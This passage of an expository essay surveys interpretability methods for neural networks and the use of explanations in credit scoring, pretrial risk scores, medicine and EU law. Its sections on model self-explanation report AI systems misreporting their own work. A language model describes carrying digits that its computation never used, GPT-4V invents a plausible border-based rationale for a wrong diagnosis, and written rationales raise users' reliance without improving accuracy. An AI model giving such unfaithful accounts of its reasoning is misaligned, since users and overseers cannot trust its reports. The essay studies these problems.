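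The tests seem to be part of the problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of them and found that two could give lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. For single-feature probes, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, slightly more than the 0.03 gap in the table. Chanin recommends a newer version of the probe test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On that version, the best single feature of a widely used autoencoder classified texts correctly 76% of the time on average, and the best five features 80%. Many concepts that people can name therefore do not match one feature neatly.

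### Attribution graphs

An explanation has to identify features and also show how they led to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for tracing this in Anthropic's models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the network's ordinary layers. It calculates those layers' outputs from sparse and mostly recognisable features. They left the attention layers unchanged.

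The substitute makes many errors. For a small research model with 18 layers, the largest version had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it ran in place of the original layers, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original model had answered correctly but without great confidence, so the match rate might be higher on easy text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the substitute had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

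To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold the attention pattern fixed. The output now matches the original exactly, but only because the corrections force it to. With these parts fixed, each feature's activity before its threshold is a sum of contributions:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t

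The resulting network of contributions is called an attribution graph. Each feature has a small table, like the one for the loan, that applies only to that prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that resembles an expert's judgment. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". The graph of the model's computation contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Pregnancy contributed most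 to these features, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

For one patient, a textbook case, the graph gives roughly what people would like from a doctor: the factors, their order of importance and the diagnosis that connects them to the answer. In a harder case, where the model suggested asking about chest pain, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was distinguishing between two heart conditions or just listing a typical symptom.

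Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method does not explain why attention moves information where it does. The substitute may also calculate the right output in a different way from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small artificial model with known workings to show that the method can replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that the pressure for sparse features encourages this. Such a graph would be "paramorphic" in Hoffman's sense.

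The main safeguard is to intervene in the original network. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature, the graphs predicted fairly well which others would change, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a change, its effects in the substitute and the original were similar, but they became less similar over further layers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research.

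### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best-known case from this work is a sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and the attribution graph shows two main routes working in parallel:

1. One route estimates the size. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other route finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "ends in 5".

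The later layers combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit route needs its middle step, a sort of memorised table, because a unit that only adds up separate contributions from each digit cannot respond only to pairs with a particular sum. Suppose such a unit responds whenever its total is above zero, and that it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are involved. At least one of the second two totals must then also be above zero, so the unit also responds to a pair that makes 4 or 6, which is why the network needs interactions between digits even for primary-school arithmetic.

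Interventions largely confirmed the two routes. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, as if it had estimated the sum's size correctly but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, although the same reasoning would give 92, so the account is incomplete. The same "6 and 9" feature was also useful outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1959 appeared in 1995. Replacing it with a "9 and 9" feature changed the year to 1998.

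Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation showed the same features as before and no carrying. The researchers think the model learned to add separately from learning to describe addition, which it learned by imitating explanations in its training text. Harries's doctors may have done something similar if they reported the policy they had been taught. The model described a correct method for adding 36 and 59, so a reader could not have discovered by checking the arithmetic that the model had used a different one.

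### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues asked which parts of a model's internal activity it can report at all. They extended the w·h readout to earlier layers by measuring how small changes at a middle layer affect h at the end, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, that translates the middle layer's activity into the terms of the last layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word is:

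score = w·(J × activity)

The highest-scoring words are those that this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. At one point in the copying, the readout showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

The patterns behind this readout account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but the model's reports depend heavily on them. Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the internal pattern for that item with the pattern for another. They split each pattern into a part that the readout could express and a remainder. The first part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variation. With both changes scaled to the same size,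 swapping this small part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Another test recalls Polanyi's point that we rely on particulars we are not attending to. The researchers gave the model a story set in the past and asked for the next word. Its prediction fitted the past tense, but "past" did not appear in the readout. The word appeared only when they asked the model when the events took place, though it had used the tense in both cases.

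The readout covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The developer studied its own models, but there has been some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after exchanges with one of the researchers, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions.

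### Networks built to be read

Some researchers train networks to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most parameters in small language models to be zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks.

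One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced the model's whole method to 12 nodes (units and the points where they read or write information) and 9 connections. One unit is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second, whose sign determines the closing mark. A parameter here is close to a decision weight that a person can read.

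Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. Deleting everything outside a circuit left the model's performance on the task intact, while deleting the circuit ruined it. In another task, the model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

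A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable systems, and they concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

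*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes networks trained to predict named concepts first and to base the final answer only on those. To identify a bird from a photograph, for instance, the first stage estimates attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second combines them in a weighted sum. If a birdwatcher sees that the network has misjudged the wing colour, she can correct that value and get a new answer.

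The weights in the second stage are visible, but the names attached to them can be misleading. Suppose a lender's network reads an application letter and scores "steady job" from 0 to 1. Applicants with steady jobs get 0.94 if they live in one district and 0.91 in another. If the weight on "steady job" is 20, the difference of 0.03 changes the final score by 0.6. In the explanation, this effect of the applicant's address would appear as an effect of her job. Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen even when nobody trains the first stage to pass on extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues trained concept detectors for handwritten fours and fives only, and the detectors' outputs for other digits still helped a second model tell odd numbers from even ones (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021).

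Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, rounding also removes useful information, so the model may become less accurate. Even without leakage, the weights do not show how the network decided that a job was steady. Einhorn's pathologists also first identified features and then combined them, and they were better at the first task.

### Experiments that are impossible on an expert

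A network's parameters are as unreadable at first sight as an expert's brain, but researchers can copy a network and train each copy differently, which they cannot do with a person. For example, a bank could make two copies of a partly trained model, continue training one on records with postcodes and the other on the same records without them, and see which decisions differ.

A network with fixed settings gives the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, whereas Hoffman's judges gave somewhat different ratings the second time. If a weighted sum fits the network's scores badly, inconsistency cannot be the reason, so the formula must have missed an interaction, a curved relationship or a factor.

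The third advantage is that researchers can change single parts of a network. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Brain surgery and electrical stimulation are too crude to replace one idea with another in a doctor's reasoning.

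These experiments require access to the model's parameters, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually does not have. Lindsey and colleagues also sometimes had to push features well beyond their normal activity to change the output, which suggests that they had found only some of the parts involved.

### Chess

Chess programs have moved from named weights to neural networks within a few years. Stockfish, a free program long among the strongest in the world, used to score positions with a formula that programmers wrote and tuned. It had terms for material, king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure, and a user could print a table showing what each term contributed. Many of the weights changed with context, by a rule that anyone could read. Each of these had one value for the middle of the game and another for the end, and the program blended the two as pieces left the board.

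In 2020 the developers added a small neural network trained on the scores of millions of positions. They reported that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written terms, which by then added almost nothing to the program's strength. Players lost the table of named contributions but got better scores. The table had never fully explained the program's choice of move, however, because the program chose by searching through a huge number of possible continuations and scoring the positions they led to.

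DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for concepts that included Stockfish's hand-written terms, and could predict many of these concepts from the network's activity. They also fitted a weighted sum of the pieces on the board to AlphaZero's evaluations, much as Hoffman did with clinicians' ratings. As training went on, the fitted piece values approached those in chess textbooks.

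In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked. They searched for patterns of activity that were stronger in the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than in inferior alternatives. They kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. Then they tested four leading grandmasters on positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before, but with so few players it is hard to rule out a general effect of practice.

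The researchers had an exact numerical pattern for each concept, but the grandmasters, like chick sexers, learned from examples with the right answers rather than from numbers or definitions.

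## Numerical explanations in credit, courts and medicine

Many organisations make important decisions with formulas that fit on one page, unlike large neural networks, which nobody can reduce to a short list of named weights. Lenders give points to loan applicants, and some American courts give points to defendants. A table of these points shows how the score is actually calculated, so it is a faithful explanation of the score. Whether it is useful depends on who reads it and what they want to know.

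### A credit scorecard

A scorecard sorts each factor into bands and gives every band a fixed number of points. Suppose that a credit card company approves anyone who has at least 170 points on this one:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 75. One: 50. Two or more: 20 |
| Share of existing credit limit in use | Under 30%: 60. From 30% to 70%: 40. Over 70%: 15 |
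| Years in current job | Under 2: 25. From 2 to 5: 35. Over 5: 45 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 3 years: 20. From 3 to 8 years: 35. Over 8 years: 50 |

An applicant has made one late payment, uses 80% of her credit limit, has been in her job for six years and opened her oldest account four years ago. Her total is 50 + 15 + 45 + 35 = 145, so the company refuses her.

Statisticians usually get the points from a logistic regression on past customers, which adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds of repayment. They then choose a convenient scale, for instance one on which every 20 points double the odds. If applicants at the cut-off have odds of 20 to 1, the odds for this applicant are:

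20 × 2^(−25/20) = 8.4 to 1

The company therefore expects about 4.8% of applicants at the cut-off to default, and about 10.6% of applicants with her score.

The bands allow for curved relationships, but the card has no interactions between factors, so one late payment lowers the score by 25 points whether the applicant has had credit for two years or for twenty. A lender that thinks this is wrong can build separate scorecards for people with short and long credit histories, and each card stays readable.

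### The reasons a refused applicant receives

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Lenders must give the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). They can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low.

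The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It lets the lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and does not require the lender to reveal the points table. But the lender must name a factor that lowered the score, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

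Someone has to decide which factors were the principal ones, and the commentary accepts two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. With some invented averages, the two methods give:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
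|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 58 | 8 | 72 | 22 |
| Limit in use | 15 | 33 | 18 | 36 | 21 |
| Years in job | 45 | 37 | −8 | 38 | −7 |
| Oldest account | 35 | 44 | 9 | 45 | 10 |

If the company gives two reasons, the first method produces "limit in use" and "age of oldest account", while the second produces "late payments" and "limit in use". The scorecard and the applicant are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of baseline, as it does with attribution methods for neural networks.

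The applicant probably wants to know what would have got her the card. She was 25 points short. A clean payment record would have added exactly 25, as would using 70% of her limit instead of 80%, but an older account could have added only 15. The first method therefore lists a reason that could not have changed the decision by itself and omits one that could have. She could easily work this out from the points table, but the law entitles her only to the reasons.

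### Points for defendants

The Public Safety Assessment is a score that many American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charity now called Arnold Ventures, paid for its development and introduced it in 2013. Its researchers worked from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. The assessment has separate scales for missing a court date, for a new arrest and for a new arrest for violence, and the points for each are public. These are the points for a new arrest:

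| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | One or two: 1. Three or more: 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One: 1. Two or more: 2 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A second table converts the total, which ranges from 0 to 13, to a scale from 1 to 6. A 21-year-old man with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one court date missed last year has 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which puts him at 5 on the scale. If he were 23, he would have 5 points and be at 4. His lawyer can check every step, and can challenge the record of the missed court date if it is wrong.

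When factors in the table tend to occur together, the points for one of them do not show how much the underlying history matters. A pending charge adds 3 points and a felony conviction adds only 1, but many people with a felony conviction have also been to prison, which adds 2 more and brings their total for the two facts to 3.

The scale for violent arrests contains an interaction between charge and age. A violent current charge adds two points, or three if the defendant is 20 or younger. The scale is still easy to read because the developers could write this single interaction as an extra line.

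The developers chose the factors and points by statistical analysis, but they also chose what to predict and how far to round the results. They left out race, sex, income, employment and home address, and the assessment does not require an interview. The score can still depend on those things indirectly, because people can have different records partly because police patrol some districts more heavily than others. The score also omits much of what a judge may hear in court, such as that the defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital, or that the evidence against him is weak.

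The points also don't determine who goes free. Each jurisdiction draws up its own chart linking scores to recommended conditions of release, and the judge can depart from it. A score of 5 might lead to weekly check-ins in one county and a recommendation to detain in another. The chart and the judge's decision reflect value judgments about how much risk the public should bear for the sake of an unconvicted person's liberty. A defendant can learn from the published points how the risk was predicted, but not how much risk was considered acceptable.

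### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable formulas in medicine comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). It starts with a project from the mid-1990s, in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

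Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected this pattern, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

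Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on about 14,000 of these patients. It had the form:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a limited number of terms for pairs of factors

Each f is a curve or step that a doctor can see on a graph, and each pair has a coloured chart. The model predicted deaths about as well as the less readable models that the researchers compared it with. The asthma term was again negative, but this time it was visible on a graph.

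The formula shows only whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk of death. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 8% with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If every asthma patient gets intensive care, the records contain only the 8% death rate for asthma patients and the 11% rate for others. Any model that fits these records well must give asthma a negative weight. The same numbers would appear if asthma protected people, or if people with asthma noticed trouble breathing sooner and reached hospital earlier. Only someone who knew how hospitals treat these patients could tell which explanation was right.

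The model also accurately predicted what it was trained to predict, how many patients die under existing care, but the hospital needed to know who would survive at home. Inspecting the weights cannot correct this mismatch, though it did lead a doctor to notice it.

The mistake was easier to catch because it looked absurd. If intensive care had lowered the death rate among asthma patients to 13% instead of 8%, asthma would have had a small positive weight. A doctor would have found that plausible, even though it badly understated the danger of sending these patients home. Readable weights therefore offer much less protection against errors that look reasonable than against errors that contradict what the reader already believes.

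A bad term in an additive model is easy to repair once someone has found it, because a doctor can change the value for asthma and leave the other terms alone. Removing asthma from the records and retraining the model is riskier, because this could shift the negative weight to factors that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing. Nobody would find a term for wheezing surprising enough to question it.

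### Whether readers notice mistakes

Caruana's doctors were specialists with time to examine a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing the weights helps ordinary users. Across several experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight factors. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

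People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at working out what it would predict for a new apartment, and in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow its advice more closely than others did when the advice was good. The study also included apartments that the model priced badly, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, which it greatly overvalued. People who could see the weights were worse at correcting these errors than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

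The weights in this experiment were exact, complete and few. Participants could use them to predict the model's behaviour, which is the most that a list of weights can offer, but this did not help them judge whether the behaviour was sensible. However, the participants were not property experts, and someone who sells apartments for a living might have noticed at once that the formula gave too much weight to bathrooms.

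The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in Britain, ran a similar test on the letters that applicants receive. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the experiment needed 8,860 people to detect a difference of five percentage points between any of three new kinds of letter and a control. Each participant judged five decisions by an imaginary credit card company. Two were correct, and the other three contained planted errors: wrong data about the applicant, too much reliance on one factor, and failure to consider a relevant factor.

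The control letter listed six facts about the applicant, such as income and late payments, beside the average for past applicants. It stated that the algorithm did not always use all of them. A second letter listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with labels such as "most important" and the direction of each effect. The third combined the first two, and the fourth added the decision rule. For one correctly rejected applicant, who had four debt collection accounts, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 such accounts in the last 24 months.

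According to the main research note, the type of letter changed how well people judged the decisions, but the effect varied with the kind of error in ways the regulator had not anticipated, and no format was a safe choice for every purpose. These results are less clear-cut than one would expect, since a list of the factors used lets a reader see that the algorithm ignored her income, while the control letter does not.

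The letters in the experiment described their factors in words, not weights. In a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski uses fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people handle information, to explain why this may be sensible. According to the theory, people who read a number store both the exact figure and the gist, a rough sense of what it means for them, and they base their decisions mostly on the gist. For example, a beachgoer who sees a precise probability of rain reduces it to "some chance of rain" or "essentially no chance", and then decides whether to go.

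Broniatowski separates an explanation, which describes the mechanism that produced an output, from an interpretation, which relates the output to the reader's purposes. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation might be irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. He argues that technical staff need explanations and most users need interpretations, and that experts also prefer to rely on meaning over detail.

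The loan officer's remark that "the debt did not worry me" is a gist in this sense and contains no amounts. If the refused cardholder receives only the points table, she can see that her credit use earned her 15 points, but not whether that is alarming or ordinary. But a gist would have hidden the asthma error, since "low risk, can go home" sounds fine until someone looks at the terms behind it.

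Even a reader who understands an explanation may not use it well. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and others in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted factors relevant to the task. People who saw gender highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than the others. People can know that a model used a suspicious factor without knowing in which cases that factor caused an error.

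*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports on an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants played loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, and so whether race or gender had played a part. Many chose not to, especially when their bonus depended on repayment. An explanation doesn't protect borrowers if the people making decisions have a reason not to read it.

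### Written reasons from language models

Many newer systems give users a paragraph of reasons instead of weights. In several experiments comparing these paragraphs with the recommendation alone, the paragraphs generally made people more likely to follow the recommendation but did not make their decisions more accurate.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describe a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful inventions. 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 real entries to a competition on global health. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference on criteria with a factual answer, but on matters of opinion people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when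 a rationale came with it. Experts were as susceptible to this as the other volunteers.

A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), measures the quality of 3,002 screening decisions by their agreement with an independent expert panel, since nobody yet knows which inventions will succeed. People with either kind of AI help did better than people without it, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the research in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions, and the rationales led people to reject more entries that the panel would have passed. The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but neither found that adding the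 rationale helped.

Medical diagnosis has firmer right answers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin. The public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from a harmless mole. They judged each picture with and without AI help, and the AI was right on ten of the twelve. The table shows how the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

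| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Plus a heat map of the regions that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Plus similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plus a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. It came out ahead overall only because the AI was usually right. If the changes in the table held at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would beat the prediction alone only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. People followed the advice more often but did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The heat map, which shows an attribution as a picture, had little effect.

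These explanations could not have been faithful in any strong sense, because one network made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then generated reasons for it. When the first network misclassified a mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited an irregular border.

The doctors had a much harder task, because they had to name the disease from a photograph without a list to choose from. Without help, they were right on their first answer 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. Each version of the experiment had about 19 doctors, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and it is unclear whether the explanations helped or hurt.

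Xu and colleagues emphasise that the AI's wrong predictions barely affected the doctors, and attribute this to the doctors' expertise. Part of the reason may be that the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. But medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports the researchers' view. The explanations also made the doctors' confidence track their correctness better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI help.

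In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o gave them a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. No style detectably changed their accuracy, even though they learned after every answer whether they had been correct.

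*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that professionals who draw up nurses' shifts liked explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that they did look more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, where they could have checked the advice themselves.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), however, found that adding written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, although the result was only just statistically significant. Even so, people overrode wrong advice no more often with an explanation (37.7% of the time) than without one (40.0%).

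The common weakness seems to be that checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading either the passage or the summary and its explanation. Both took the same effort, and people simply accepted the summary. Helena Vasconcelos, who studies this problem at Stanford, expects people to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. The cardholder's points table is simpler, since adding four numbers is far easier than estimating her risk of default. A paragraph about the border of a mole saves the reader no work, because she has to examine the mole to know whether the paragraph is true.

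### The European Court's ruling on formulas

European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a formula counts as an explanation. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The dispute over its answer went through several Austrian authorities before a court in Vienna referred it to the Court of Justice.

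The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court interpreted this phrase in light of the right's purpose, which is to help people contest such a decision and express their point of view, as the GDPR allows. They cannot do either without understanding how the decision was made. The GDPR also requires companies to communicate concisely and intelligibly. In the Court's view, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets that requirement, even if accurate, because the customer could not use it.

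The company must instead explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data. The word "actually" rules out plausible stories like those GPT-4V wrote about moles. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It added that having a complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty.

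Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets. The Court held that a company with this concern must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the customer may see. It also found that EU law does not permit Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing an automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The agency therefore cannot argue that the lender made the decision.

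An explanation following the Court's approach might tell the refused cardholder, "You scored 145 and needed 170. We would have approved you if you had made no late payment, or if you were using no more than 70% of your limit." This is more useful than either pair of reasons the American methods produced, and it reveals only a little of the scorecard. A lender that uses a neural network could produce a similar explanation by rerunning the network on altered data.

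The lender would still have to choose which changes to report. With twenty factors, many combinations of small changes might have led to approval, and it could pick the ones that make its system look most reasonable. The explanation also leaves out the reasons for the cut-off and the points. A customer who thinks it unfair to lose 25 points for one late payment learns that she lost them, which is enough for her to object but not to show that she is right.

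### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies regardless of how much a human took part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

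Article 86 refers to a list of uses in an annex to the Act, which includes credit scoring of individuals and several uses by police and courts. Most diagnostic software is not on the list, because the Act treats it as high-risk through the rules on medical devices instead. A patient would therefore usually have no right under Article 86 to learn why a program classified a mole as melanoma. A simple scorecard may fall outside the Act altogether, since the Act is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules set entirely by people.

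Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement appears to cover the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Read literally, the law would already grant the right to an explanation, but only for a category of systems whose definition does not yet apply. For now, a refused borrower who wants an explanation has a much better chance under the GDPR and the ruling in CK's case.

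## Whether machines should explain more than experts do

CK, the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract, had a right to an explanation because a program had assessed CK's creditworthiness. That right would not have applied if an employee had made the assessment from experience. American credit law distinguishes less between the two, since lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether the decision came from an officer or a scorecard. Philosophers disagree about whether people should demand more explanation for machines' decisions than for human ones.

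### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that critics of algorithms ask too much. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque, because they often do not know what moved them and invent reasons afterwards.
2. We accept the explanations that people can give, despite these limits.
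3. Developers can make algorithms at least as transparent as people.
4. Demanding more of algorithms is therefore a double standard.

The evidence on self-knowledge only partly supports the first premise. The doctors Harries studied overrated some of the facts they used, but people choosing homes were quite accurate about the weights they gave to different factors. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, notes that Zerilli and colleagues start from the claim that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives and draw the much stronger conclusion that human decisions are never more transparent than those of machines.

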